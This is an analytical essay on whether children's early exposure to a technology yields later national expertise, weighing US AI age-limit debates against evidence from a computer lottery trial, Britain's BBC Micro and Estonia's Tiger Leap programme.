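# Does Early Childhood Exposure to a Technology Produce Later National Expertise?

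## The claim and how it can be tested

The early-exposure argument holds that children who use a new technology early are more likely to become adults who can build and improve it, and that a country whose children start early will lead in that technology a generation later. Britain acted on a version of this argument when it put microcomputers into schools in the 1980s, as did Estonia with school computers in the 1990s. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence, as American states pass or consider laws that bar people below a certain age from using chatbots. One objection to these laws is that a country that keeps its children from using AI will later lack people who can build it.

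The laws deal with two kinds of product. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a partner in an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, helps with many tasks, including study, writing and programming. A minor who loses access to AI companions may still have access to general-purpose chatbots, so how much an age limit reduces learning depends heavily on which product it covers.

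"Early childhood" usually means birth to age eight, but the dispute over AI covers everyone under 18. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bar all minors from using AI companions. School rules set cutoffs between those ages. New York City's one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils covers classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Mamdani to New York City kids*. Norway generally keeps AI out of grades one to seven, and France permits it in class only from roughly the eighth grade, according to Xinhua's *How young is too young for AI?* (2026). The argument about future experts is mostly about older children, and evidence about six-year-olds is weak evidence about sixteen-year-olds.

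### Who has made the claim

The national version of the claim is clearest in an order that President Donald Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The official text in the Federal Register, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), makes it US policy to introduce young people to AI early, so that the country will have workers who are prepared for AI and "the next generation of American AI innovators". On its *AI education* page, the White House says more bluntly that it wants young people to gain "interest and expertise in AI technology from an early age" so that America can "maintain global dominance". Its fact sheet from the day of the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), uses almost the same words.

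Chinese officials reason in a similar way. The government wants schools at every level to teach AI literacy by 2030, according to *不只跟美拚晶片 中國2億學生全面學AI 連上課表現都給機器分析* (李, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that draws on Reuters. China has close to 200 million primary and secondary pupils. The plan's stated purpose is to strengthen national innovation and prepare for competition with the United States.

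Trump's order does not mention age limits. It sets up a national AI contest for students, online teaching materials, teacher training, apprenticeships, and AI courses in high schools. A country could do all of that and still bar minors from using AI companions. The order also calls for resources for "lifelong learners", which fits poorly with the idea that people who start late cannot catch up.

The best-known argument against a ban came six months later, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. The bill would have kept under-18s from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful actions. Newsom feared that its broad wording might amount to a total ban. In his veto message, printed in the California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he wrote that "we cannot prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" by keeping them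 from these tools altogether. In his view, adolescents need to learn what AI is, how it works and how to judge its output for bias and misinformation. His argument was about what young people need in order to live with AI, and he did not mention a race with other countries or a future supply of researchers.

Commentators who oppose bans mostly make the same kind of argument. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026) that denying children supervised AI tools "handicaps them in a future that will demand these skills". The R Street Institute's *Beyond the Screen* warns of a "permanent AI literacy gap" between rich and poor pupils, since wealthy families will find private ways around any restriction. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, bases its case against a ban in *How Policymakers Should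 (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) on the support that chatbots give young people at all hours, on privacy, on free speech and on doubts that bans work. It does not argue from competitiveness there, though one might expect it to.

Industry came closer to a national argument when trade groups such as TechNet ran advertisements saying that AB 1064 would harm innovation, as the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reported. But harm to innovation can mean harm to what companies are building now, rather than to what today's children will build in 2045. After the veto, TechNet praised Newsom for protecting students' access to learning tools.

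In its strongest form, the argument would run roughly as follows. A small number of exceptional people account for much of the progress in a field. Interest in a subject often forms before 18, and someone who starts at 12 has six years of practice by 18, when a late starter begins. China is starting its pupils now. A country that makes its own children wait will produce fewer exceptional people, and it will not make up the lost years because its rivals keep advancing. None of the people above makes this whole argument. Trump describes what is at stake for the country but does not address age limits, while Newsom, Barkley and the R Street Institute oppose the limits on the basis of children's needs. Anyone who says that a chatbot ban will make a country lose its lead is relying on the combined argument.

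Skill with AI can help an individual without giving her country an advantage. National advantage means that a country has more or better experts than it would otherwise have had, *relative to other countries*. If every country gives its children chatbots and gains a tenth more experts, no country has gained an advantage. Nor does a country gain one if a teenager who handles AI well beats another applicant to a job that one of them was going to get anyway. She is better off, but the country has as many experts as before. The R Street Institute's worry about poorer pupils may be reason enough to oppose a ban on grounds of fairness, but it bears on national advantage only if talented children in poor schools never enter the field because they had no contact with AI.

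Some people also want the country to lead in AI but draw the opposite conclusion, that restricting children's use will help. In *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, Brad Littlejohn and Sam Hiner argue that AI companions will weaken children's attention, self-control and critical thinking, and so leave the country unfit to compete. They add that AI companies now use scarce research talent to make companions more lifelike. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Marsha Blackburn likewise pairs a ban on companions for minors with winning "the global race for AI supremacy". Littlejohn and Hiner have no more evidence about adult expertise than their opponents do. But they do show that wanting to beat China is not a reason for or against age limits until someone knows whether early use helps or harms later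 expertise.

### Five links

There are several steps between a child having a chatbot and a country having an advantage, and a study usually covers only one or two of them. It helps to distinguish four terms. *Access* is having a device or service available, whether or not anyone uses it. *Exposure* is broader and includes any contact during childhood with a technology, with the people who make it, or with teaching about it. *User skill* is the ability to operate a technology, such as opening files or prompting a chatbot. *Expertise* is the ability to build, study or improve it at a professional level.

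| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access leads to use | Children with the device or service use it much more than similar children without it | The devices sit idle, or the other children get the same use elsewhere |
| Use leads to user skill | Users do better than comparable non-users on a test of operating the technology | Both groups score alike, or non-users draw level after brief instruction |
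| User skill leads to expertise | More of the exposed children later take degrees or jobs in the field, file patents or publish research | They operate the technology better and enter the field no more often |
| More experts give national advantage | The country's share of leading researchers, firms or inventions rises against that of its rivals | The experts emigrate, or rivals add as many of their own |
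| A later start cannot make up the loss | People who began at 18 still trail those who began at 12 after equal training as adults | The gap closes within a few years of study or work |

Teenagers who have access to chatbots do seem to use them. A Pew Research Center survey of February 2026, which the Cato Institute (2026) cites against the GUARD Act, found that over half of US teenagers use chatbots for help with schoolwork. It is less clear how a ban would affect that use, since children often get around bans, as ITIF points out. This argument is of limited use to opponents of age limits, because if most teenagers evade the rule, it protects few of them but also deprives few of them of practice.

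The step from user skill to expertise matters much more to the claim. Using a chatbot takes little technical knowledge because it responds to plain language. Building one takes mathematics, programming and statistics, all of which a pupil can learn without a chatbot account. A teenager who enjoys using AI might go on to study how it works, or might let the chatbot do the programming homework and learn less of what an expert needs. Both outcomes are plausible, and a survey of how many children use AI cannot show which one occurs.

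The argument depends most on the claim that people who start later do not catch up. A law that bars minors from a product stops applying to them when they turn eighteen, before most people have chosen a profession and before nearly all specialised training in AI begins. If late starters catch up, an age limit does not reduce the country's expertise, even if the argument's other claims are true.

### A sum for the extra experts

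The size of the effect depends on three quantities:

**extra experts = children whose exposure changes × change in each child's chance of becoming an expert × share who stay in the country**

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. In this example, an age limit delays first use of AI from 12 to 18 for 1,000,000 children. Of every 10,000 children who start at 12, 10 become AI experts, compared with 9 of every 10,000 who start at 18 and 5 of every 10,000 who never use it. Lifting the limit therefore raises each child's chance of becoming an expert by 1 in 10,000. Four in five experts stay in the country, so it gains 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 80 experts, in addition to the 720 it would have had from this group with the limit in place.

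Comparing children who start at 12 with those who never start is an easy mistake. It gives a change in chance of 5 in 10,000 and a gain of 400 experts, which is five times too many. The comparison is wrong because no age limit now under discussion would keep anyone from AI for life.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If half the children would have evaded the limit, lifting it changes exposure for only 500,000 and adds 40 experts. If late starters catch up completely, lifting it adds none. If relying on chatbots at 12 keeps children from learning some of what experts need, so that only 8 in 10,000 early starters become experts, lifting the limit leaves the country with 80 fewer experts.

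The calculation counts every expert equally, though one outstanding researcher may matter more than a hundred competent ones. It leaves out experts who arrive from abroad, and a country could gain the same number by recruiting 80 of them without changing anything for its children. It also doesn't account for the delay, since a 12-year-old in 2026 who goes on to a doctorate will finish it around 2040, when the field may look nothing like it does now.

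### Finding the change in each child's chance

Researchers can use census figures and migration records to estimate roughly how many children a rule affects and how many experts leave. The change in each child's chance of becoming an expert is harder to estimate, because it compares what happened to a group of children with what would have happened to them without the programme or rule. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to use other people as a comparison.

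Children who did not get a technology are often a poor comparison group for those who did, because the two groups already differ in other ways. This distortion is called selection. 李 mentions a 13-year-old at a private school in Beijing who has used AI to develop more than 200 apps, including a second-hand marketplace, and pitches his business ideas to investors. He may well become an expert, but his school also teaches robotics and programming, and very few children of any generation pitch to investors at 13. Comparing him with an average pupil would attribute to AI the effects of everything else that sets him apart.

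A randomised trial removes it by assigning the programme by chance, so the two groups start out alike except for chance differences. Fairlie and Bahr describe one such trial in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings* (2018). In autumn 2006, researchers offered free home computers to new full-time students on financial aid at Butte College, a community college in northern California. There were 286 valid applications and money for 141 computers, so a lottery decided who received one. The computers were refurbished office machines with word-processing and spreadsheet software. More than 90 per cent of the winners had collected theirs by the end of November.

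Among students who answered a survey near the end of the second academic year, two-thirds of the winners and half of the losers rated their computer skills as very good or excellent. The students rated themselves, and about a third of the participants did not answer. Even so, a gap of that size suggests that access had led to use and use to user skill, which are the first links in the chain.

The winners did not earn detectably more than the losers in any of the seven years from 2007 to 2013. Fairlie and Bahr matched all the participants to California's unemployment-insurance records for those years, so the comparison did not depend on anyone answering a questionnaire. The winners earned an average of $2,640 a quarter and the losers $2,808, a difference that chance could easily produce. The winners were no more likely to have a job. They were also no more likely to be enrolled in college,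 which might have explained their low earnings.

Fairlie and Bahr then looked at the Current Population Survey, a large US government household survey in which computers had not been randomly assigned. People with a computer at home earned more and were more likely to have a job or be in college, and these associations were large and statistically significant. It is more likely that people with better prospects bought computers than that the computers improved their prospects. Matching, a common remedy that compares owners only with non-owners who have similar recorded characteristics, may not solve this problem. Fairlie and Bahr also have doubts about studies that use it.

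The result does not carry over very far to children and AI. The participants were 25 years old on average, and 29 per cent of them already owned a computer of some kind. The outcome was earnings, which can stay flat on average even if one or two people become experts. The experiment found no benefit, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. After adjustment for the students' backgrounds, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, ran from a loss of $937 a quarter to a gain of $429. That gain would be substantial, at 15 per cent of what the losers earned.

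Like an age limit, the lottery changed when many of the losers got a decent computer. By the summer of 2008, 28 per cent of the losers who answered the survey had got a new one, and Fairlie and Bahr expect that more did so later.

Governments seldom assign school programmes by lottery. When they do not, researchers look for a natural experiment, which is a rule, date or place of rollout that separates people almost as arbitrarily as a lottery would. For example, if Butte College had given a computer to everyone who enrolled after a certain day, researchers could have compared students who enrolled just before that day with students who enrolled just after. But something else may have changed on the same day, such as tuition fees or the local job market, and the researchers would have to argue that it did not. A lottery removes the need for that argument because it decides at random who gets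 a computer.

Experts are rare, so studying them takes very large samples, which natural experiments can provide. On the invented numbers above, 141 free computers would produce about one-seventieth of an extra expert. A trial would need about 1.5 million children in each group to detect a rise from 9 to 10 experts per 10,000 children, with the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Even a doubling from 10 to 20 would take about 23,500 in each group. A rule that covers a whole state or country can reach that many people, unlike a lottery at one college. Researchers more often study outcomes that are more common and come sooner, such as taking a computing course or a degree in the subject, but this leaves open whether those students become experts.

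## Britain's Computer Literacy Project and the BBC Micro

Britain in the 1980s comes closer than most cases to a national test of the early-exposure argument. The BBC and the government brought computers into homes and schools from 1982, and the children who used them are now middle-aged, so any effect on their expertise has had time to appear. But neither a lottery nor a staggered rollout determined which children got a computer, so the evidence is limited to sales records, people's recollections and the careers of a few engineers.

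### How the BBC came to sell a computer

The project began with a fear about adults' jobs. In 1978 the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a film about how cheap microprocessors might affect employment. John Radcliffe, who later ran the computer project, recalled in a BBC interview that the cabinet had watched it. According to the BBC's *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, Britain seemed "woefully unprepared" for the new technology and risked losing jobs and competitiveness.

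Tilly Blyth, then a curator at the Science Museum in London, describes what happened next in *The legacy of BBC Micro*, a 2012 report for the innovation foundation Nesta. In early 1980 Sheila Innes, head of the BBC's adult education department, sent two of her staff to find out about microelectronics. A government training agency paid £10,000 for them to visit seven countries, including Japan and the United States, and in August 1980 their findings went to every member of parliament. The two staff recommended teaching children about computing as well as training adults. But Innes's department made programmes for adults, and it modelled its Computer Literacy Project on an earlier campaign that had taught adults to read.

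The first television series, *The Computer Programme*, began on January 11, 1982. The BBC backed it with books, a thirty-hour programming course that viewers could take at home or at a local college, and a service that directed people to classes and computer clubs.

The producers also wanted viewers to write their own programs in BASIC, a programming language for beginners. Manufacturers used different dialects of BASIC, so a program shown on television would have failed on many viewers' machines. The BBC first asked the manufacturers to adopt a common version, but they refused unless somebody else paid for the chips. It then turned to Newbury Laboratories, a partly state-owned firm, which failed to produce a workable machine. Finally the BBC wrote its own specification and invited seven companies to bid. Acorn, a small Cambridge firm, won after its engineers built a working prototype in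 less than a week. The best-known bidder, Clive Sinclair, already had a successful home computer and did not want to change its BASIC to suit the BBC.

### Homes first, then schools

The BBC meant the BBC Micro for adults at home, though people now remember it as the school computer. Blyth quotes Richard Millwood, who worked on educational software at the time, as saying the producers "didn't want to scare people off with all the young geeks". In 1982 the typical main user was a middle-class man under 45 who had used a computer before. Only 17 per cent of these users said anyone else had used the machine.

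Late-night episodes drew between 500,000 and 1.2 million viewers, and 16 per cent of adults saw at least one programme. The BBC had expected to sell 12,000 computers, but archive records that Blyth collected show 13,385 sold by May 1982, 160,000 by October 1983 and about 500,000 by January 1986. Steve Furber, one of the machine's designers, puts total sales at about 1.5 million in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Furber* (2012). The BBC's web history gives more than 2 million by 1983, which contradicts its own archives. It also puts enrolment in the thirty-hour course at 160,000, but Blyth found only about 5,000 direct enrolments in three years, plus thousands more at local colleges. The web history's figure looks more like coursebook sales.

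Schools got their computers through separate government schemes. In 1981 the Department of Trade and Industry offered to pay part of the cost of one computer for each secondary school, which could choose a BBC Micro or a machine from Research Machines, another British firm. In October 1982 it extended the offer to primary schools and added the Sinclair Spectrum to the list. The department wanted to help British industry as well as pupils. The BBC Micro became the standard choice. According to a BBC paper that Blyth cites, 80 per cent of schools had adopted its more expensive version by 1985.

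Access to computers spread through British schools within about four years, but the amount of use varied enormously, and a school with a BBC Micro did not necessarily give its pupils much time on it. Education accounted for a quarter of the machine's sales by October 1983, or about 40,000 machines, one for every 250 of Britain's roughly ten million schoolchildren. One man who answered Blyth's questionnaire remembered three machines for 1,500 pupils. If one child at a time had used each machine throughout a 25-hour school week, every pupil would have had three minutes a week. Others remembered teachers who kept the computers locked up or who knew less about them than the pupils did.

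### The case for a lasting effect

Archives of IT's *The BBC Computer Literacy Project* makes the boldest claim, that the project "created a generation who understood computing concepts". In *The BBC Micro* (2012), Chris Garcia, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, says that young people who set up small firms to write software for the machine later made Britain's games industry the third strongest in the world. Eben Upton, who invented the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer for learning to program, first learned computing on a BBC Micro.

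Several founders credit the BBC Micro with shaping their careers. Blyth quotes a founder of the music website Last.fm who started programming on one in the 1980s, took a computer science degree and says the machine directly influenced his career. Another man used his to write administration software for his sixth-form college, sold several dozen copies to other schools and later set up three companies. He says none of this would have happened without the computer.

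These stories are plausible because a home computer in 1982 did very little until someone typed in instructions. Children who wanted a game often copied the program from a magazine, line by line, and some of them began to change the code. Using the machine was therefore close to learning to program, much closer than using a chatbot is to learning to build one. Even if the BBC Micro produced programmers, it is better evidence for teaching children to program than for giving them chatbots.

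The clearest figures on the project's effect are about adults. A guide to part-time classes in London listed 106 computing courses in 1982 and 299 in 1984–85, some of which it described as linked to the BBC. Blyth also shows that computing made up a growing share of undergraduates' passes at A-level, the exams taken at about 18. But that growth began in 1979, more than two years before the first broadcast, and the undergraduates of 1984 were about 16 when *The Computer Programme* began. Blyth acknowledges that the figures do not show a direct link to the project.

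### Blyth's interviews and questionnaire

To find out whether the project had a legacy, Blyth drew on an online questionnaire and 26 interviews, mostly with BBC staff, Acorn engineers and technology company founders. In March 2012 she emailed the questionnaire to about 150 people in digital and creative industries who seemed likely to have created a lot of economic value, and publicised it on Twitter. Of the 372 people who started it, 292 finished. Those who gave their age at first contact with a computer had often been between 7 and 13, so they were describing the effect of something that happened about thirty years earlier.

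Fifty-eight per cent of Blyth's respondents worked for companies that develop software, and 42 per cent had helped set up their company. More than half had first used a computer at home and 31 per cent at school. Eighty-seven per cent had used a BBC Micro, and 82 per cent of those had written programs on it. Of the 286 who answered a question about whether affordable microcomputers had influenced their interests and careers, the vast majority said yes.

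Many successful people in British technology enjoyed early computers and believe they benefited from them, but this evidence cannot show how many would have succeeded anyway. Blyth asked people who had done well about their childhoods, but did not survey people of the same age who became nurses or accountants. With BBC Micros in most schools, perhaps 87 per cent of the accountants had used one too, in which case having used one would not help predict who became an expert. People who had loved the machine were also more likely to spend time on a questionnaire about it, and Blyth says that her sample does not represent the population.

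Blyth found that 67 per cent of respondents who had owned a BBC Micro worked in software development, against 58 per cent of all respondents. She calls these percentages "tentative at best", which seems right. Only 106 owners answered the question, and even in a random sample of that size the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Families who could spend £335 on a computer probably differed from other families in ways that also affect careers.

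### Who designed the ARM processor

ARM is the best example of a national advantage that came out of the BBC Micro. The company licenses its processor designs to other firms. By 2012 those firms had shipped more than 30 billion chips, and 90 per cent of smartphones contained an ARM processor. Blyth traces this success directly to the BBC Micro, and she is right that without the machine Acorn would probably not have designed a processor. But the people who designed that processor had grown up before anyone could buy a home computer.

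Furber was born in 1953. In his last year at school he wrote programs by punching holes in cards, which his teacher posted to a computer in London, and the printout came back about two weeks later. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, then took a doctorate in aerodynamics, during which he began building computers as a hobby. He joined Acorn full time in 1981, at about 28. His colleague Sophie Wilson was born in 1957. In the University of Cambridge's *Sophie Wilson* (2017), she says that she took a job in an electronics laboratory after leaving school, failed her second year of mathematics at Cambridge and switched to a one-year course in computing. Wilson was 26 and Furber was 30 when they started on the ARM processor in 1983.

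Their childhoods may still have mattered. Wilson's family built equipment, including oscilloscopes, for her mother's school physics laboratory. Furber's father was an engineer, and Furber competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1970, as he told Archives of IT, an oral history archive of British computing. Both knew mathematics and practical electronics before they took up computing, and they learned the rest as adults.

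*Speciation through Entrepreneurial Spin-off* (Garnsey, Lorenzoni and Ferriani, 2008) explains why Acorn, a maker of school computers, designed its own processor. A supplier had sold Acorn faulty chips for the BBC Micro, and the company wanted to be able to design its own. Its engineers had also tried the new processors on the market and found them too slow. Researchers at Berkeley had shown that a processor with a small set of simple instructions could be both fast and cheap to design. Wilson designed the instructions and Furber the internal structure. Acorn had already hired experienced chip designers but had little for them to do, and they turned the plans into silicon. The first chip worked on April 26, 1985.

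Children appear once in this history, when Furber and Wilson visited a company in Arizona in 1983. It designed microprocessors in a bungalow and, Furber told Blyth, employed "school kids" to do some of the work on Apple computers. The two came away thinking they could design a processor too. But the children were American, and it was the company's small size that impressed Furber and Wilson.

British children contributed mainly as customers. Acorn's turnover rose from less than £1 million in 1979–80 to over £20 million in 1982, after it won the BBC contract. Furber told Archives of IT that the government then announced a budget for school computers each year, and that this money became so important that it limited Acorn's growth. The orders paid trained adults to work on a hard problem, and could have had the same effect if the computers had gone to adult education colleges.

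ARM also needed help from abroad. Acorn ran out of money in 1985, and the Italian company Olivetti bought most of it. In 1990 Apple wanted Acorn's processor for a handheld device but did not want to depend on a competitor, so it put £1.5 million into a joint venture, which became ARM. Hermann Hauser, who co-founded Acorn and later invested in Cambridge firms, had come from Austria and held a doctorate in physics. Garnsey and colleagues count more than thirty start-ups besides ARM that came directly or indirectly out of Acorn.

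John Biggs, one of ARM's twelve founding engineers, got a BBC Micro from his father. He took his final university exams in 1985, so he was probably about 18 when the machine went on sale. He spent the summer of 1982 working at Acorn. By 2006 ARM had 1,659 employees, and some of them had surely learned to program on a BBC Micro as children. That would be the kind of effect the early-exposure argument predicts, but no one has measured it.

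France also placed a large public order with a national firm. In January 1985 Prime Minister Laurent Fabius announced *Informatique pour tous* ("computing for all"), a plan to put about 120,000 computers into some 50,000 schools and colleges and to train 110,000 teachers. Most of the computers came from Thomson, a state-owned electronics company that the government hoped to strengthen. Thomson gave up home computers by the end of the decade, and the order produced nothing like ARM. This suggests that a government cannot count on school computer orders to produce something like ARM, and that Acorn's results owed a great deal to the particular engineers it had hired. Thomson's failure leaves open whether French pupils became better programmers.

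### The cheaper rivals

Without the BBC Micro, many British children would have used another computer. Sinclair's ZX81 went on sale in 1981, before the first broadcast, and sold about 1.5 million. His Spectrum, launched in 1982, cost less than £200. According to Blyth, Sinclair's machines far outsold the BBC's. Of her questionnaire respondents, 84 per cent had owned a computer other than a BBC Micro in the 1980s. Nineteen per cent had started on a Sinclair and 18 per cent on a BBC machine.

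The games industry had other starting points. *Elite*, the most famous game for the BBC Micro, sold over a million copies. David Braben, who wrote it with Ian Bell while they were students at Cambridge, had developed his three-dimensional graphics on an earlier Acorn machine, the Atom. He did not own a BBC Micro until Acorn offered the pair an advance and he took his half in equipment. A factory in Dundee made computers for Sinclair, and many workers' families got hold of the machines. The city later produced a cluster of games companies, including the one that created *Grand Theft Auto*.

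Dan, one of Blyth's respondents, shows how hard it is to separate the BBC Micro's influence from that of other home computers. He says he owes his career to the BBC Micro, on which he came to love programming, but he was already fascinated by computers at 13, when his mother bought a ZX81. He later earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence, founded start-ups in Silicon Valley and worked for Apple and Google. Even if the BBC Micro made him an expert, much of the benefit went to the United States.

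The project probably helped to sell rival computers, so they are an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the BBC. One respondent recalled that his parents, who were poor, were willing to buy a ZX81 because of the BBC's machine. He also thought the BBC Micro had made owning a computer respectable for people without a professional background. According to a leaflet in the Centre for Computing History's *BBC Computer Literacy Project*, the BBC designed its programmes to be useful to owners of other computers too. The project may therefore have led some families to buy a computer when they would otherwise have bought nothing. It probably made much less difference to children whose parents would have bought a Sinclair anyway.

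### Boys, girls and the home computer

Home computers reached boys more than girls, and some researchers think this helped drive women out of the field. Women's share of American computer science degrees peaked at about 37 per cent in 1984 and had fallen to about 18 per cent by 2010, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. The fall began as the first teenagers with home computers reached university. But the fall could have other causes, such as limits on admission in the mid-1980s, when many American departments had more applicants than they could teach.

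Jane Margolis and Allan Fisher looked for an explanation by interviewing more than 100 computing students at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1990s. In *Unlocking the Clubhouse* (2002), they describe families who bought a computer for a son or put the shared one in his room. Boys arrived at university with years of practice, and girls who had little concluded that they did not belong there. There is a hint of the same pattern in Britain. In Blyth's questionnaire, the most common reason people gave for their first interest in computers was a parent's enthusiasm, usually the father's.

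This is some of the better evidence that early access affects who enters a field, but much weaker evidence that it increases the number of experts. If a university has 100 places and boys with home computers take ten that girls would otherwise have taken, the country still trains 100 people, and the university may have turned away some of the most talented applicants. The girls' late start also proved possible to overcome. After Carnegie Mellon stopped favouring applicants who could already program and offered beginners their own way into the degree, women's share of new students rose from 7 per cent in 1995 to 42 per cent in 2000. Margolis and Fisher found that earlier programming experience was a poor predictor of success.

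### The warnings of 2011 and 2012

In August 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, told an audience in Edinburgh that Britain was throwing away its computing heritage. He said its schools were "teaching how to use software" but gave pupils no idea how it is made. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reached a similar conclusion in its January 2012 report *Shut down or restart?*, which described dwindling enthusiasm for computing.

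The number of pupils taking A-level computing had fallen by 60 per cent since 2003, according to the Royal Society's *Lack of specialist ICT teachers must be addressed by Department for Education*. Entries for the A-level in information and communication technology (ICT), which dealt more with using computers, also fell, by 34 per cent. Blyth cites government figures showing that the number of undergraduates studying computer science fell by 23 per cent over a decade.

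Channel 4 News' *Can UK schools reboot 'joke' computer lessons?* reported that only 35 per cent of ICT teachers were specialists in the subject, compared with 74 per cent of mathematics teachers. This would be a strange result if early exposure gave a country a lasting lead, because a child who learned BASIC at 12 in 1984 was 40 in 2012, the right age to be running a company or a school department. People who could program may have found better-paid work outside teaching, which would be good for British companies but would leave the next generation of pupils with fewer specialist teachers.

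Defenders of the BBC project can reply that the decline supports their case, because interest fell after schools replaced the limited programming they had taught in the 1980s with word processing and presentations. That may be part of the explanation, although American universities also lost computing students after the technology crash of 2000, which made the industry look risky. Blyth does not compare how many people from each birth year went on to work in computing in Britain and in similar countries, which would be a better test than exam entries.

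The decline counts against the idea that access to a technology is enough to produce expertise. The pupils who turned away from A-level computing after 2003 had grown up with far more computers, at home and at school, than the children of 1982. They could use the machines well but had less reason to learn how computers worked, since the software no longer required it. The Royal Society and Schmidt asked for programming lessons and more teachers who understood programming, and neither thought the problem was a shortage of computers.

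## Estonia's school computers and its AI programme

Estonia began a national programme of school computing about fifteen years after Britain, with less money and with internet access as a main aim. People who were at school when the programme's first computers arrived are now roughly 36 to 48, old enough to have become experts. A former minister says that many of them founded technology firms. Estonia has since started a second programme, using a chatbot, and its government gives economic competitiveness as a reason.

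### Tiger Leap

On February 21, 1996, less than five years after Estonia became independent of the Soviet Union, President Lennart Meri announced on television a plan called Tiger Leap to put computers and internet connections into every Estonian school. "Whoever is late will miss out," he said, according to Estonian World's *Estonia's Tiger Leap* (2026), which is close to the argument for early exposure.

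The idea came from Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then ambassador to the United States and later president. He had read an analysis of why thirteen countries had prospered and concluded from it that they all had a large share of technically educated people. About 17,000 pupils were finishing upper secondary school, so he proposed buying 17,000 computers, for $10–15 million. The purchase would give pupils access to computers, though his aim was expertise. When someone asked him where the plan might fail, he said that children would learn to use computers and many of their teachers would not.

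Estonia set up the Tiger Leap Foundation in 1997 to run the programme. The education ministry had already been buying computers for schools for years, and about 150 of the country's 600 schools could reach the internet or send e-mail over a telephone line. In 1997 the foundation bought 743 more computers, little more than one per school. It put more effort into training teachers, and that year 3,818 of them, nearly a quarter of the profession, took a free 40-hour course in basic computing.

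From 1999 the foundation matched what local governments spent on school computers. In ScienceGuide's *Estonia’s visionary force*, Jaak Aaviksoo, the education minister who had launched the programme with Ilves and Meri, says that if teachers persuaded a local government or business to invest €5,000, the programme added the same amount. Matching made a small budget go further, but it also sent more money to places that already had keen teachers and willing councils. Any comparison of pupils from well-equipped schools with pupils from other schools has to account for that selection.

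All schools had computers by 2000 and internet connections by 2001, according to Education Estonia's *How it all began?*, an official account. The claim about internet connections is true only if dial-up counts, since the Tiger Leap Foundation says that in 2000 three-quarters of schools had a permanent connection and the rest could dial up. The foundation then says the share with a permanent connection rose from 63 to 90 per cent during 2002, which does not fit the earlier figure unless it had changed its definition. It reports permanent connections in all schools only at the beginning of 2005.

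By 1999 the foundation had trained more than half of the teachers, but to its "big disappointment" most still did not use computers in their lessons. A survey published in 2003 found that teachers prepared materials on a computer and then taught without one. Much of the software was for subjects such as geography, biology and Estonian, and included an encyclopaedia, an atlas and a simulated nature trip. In later national trial tests, more than 90 per cent of pupils had the computing skills the curriculum expected, which is good evidence that they could use computers.

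Estonia added a separate programme for robotics and programming, ProgeTiger, in 2012. The skills it teaches are closer to those an expert needs, but a child who started school that year is still only about 21.

### Skype's engineers

At a summit on teaching in Amsterdam in 2013, Aaviksoo, who was education minister again, said that Estonia had so many technology start-ups because of the pupils of fifteen years earlier. He had seen "several dozens" of these companies in five years. Ilves similarly recalls one of the founders telling him, "I was a Tiger Leap child," when he visited a start-up in Tartu.

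The ages fit, since someone at school in 1998 was between about 22 and 34 in 2013, a common age range for starting a company. But the programme covered every school in the country, so, as with the BBC Micro, almost everyone in that age group had contact with it, whatever career they chose. Aaviksoo offered no comparison with people who did not get the programme.

Skype, the internet-calling service, is easier to check because it is one company with a known founding date. Niklas Zennström, a Swede, and Janus Friis, a Dane, founded it in 2003, and a small group of Estonian engineers wrote the software. Three of them, Ahti Heinla, Priit Kasesalu and Jaan Tallinn, were born in 1972, left school around 1990, and were about 25 when Tiger Leap delivered its first computers.

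| Person | Born | Age in 1997 | Later work | Contact with Tiger Leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinla, Kasesalu and Tallinn | 1972 | 25 | Wrote Skype's software | None at school |
| Sten Tamkivi | about 1978 | about 19 | Senior figure at Skype | Helped to plan it as a pupil |
| Taavet Hinrikus | 1981 | 16 | Skype's first employee, co-founder of the payments firm Wise | Last years of school |
| Markus Villig | 1993 | 3 or 4 | Founder of the taxi firm Bolt | All of his schooling |

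Tamkivi contributed to Tiger Leap, though he could easily be mistaken for a product of it. In late 1995 Aaviksoo wanted a pupil's opinion, so he put Tamkivi, a 17-year-old from Tartu, on the committee that planned the programme. Tamkivi later helped the foundation turn its website for teachers into a larger portal. He was leaving school at about the time the programme's computers arrived.

Tiger Leap began too late to have produced Skype's original engineers, but they may well owe their careers to computers they used as children. Heinla, Kasesalu and Tallinn could all program as teenagers, and in 1989, at about 17, they sold a computer game called *Kosmonaut* abroad. If early exposure did lead to their careers, it did so for a few enthusiasts who found computers in a country that had hardly any, and a national programme for all pupils may not produce more people like them.

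Younger founders fit the timeline better. Hinrikus was still at school when the programme began, and Villig, who started Bolt at 19, attended schools that had computers from his first day. Skype also hired many more engineers after 2003, some of whom must have come from Tiger Leap schools. But Hinrikus learned the business at Skype before he co-founded Wise in 2011, and Villig's older brother Martin, who helped him build Bolt, had also worked at Skype.

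### Other explanations for the start-ups

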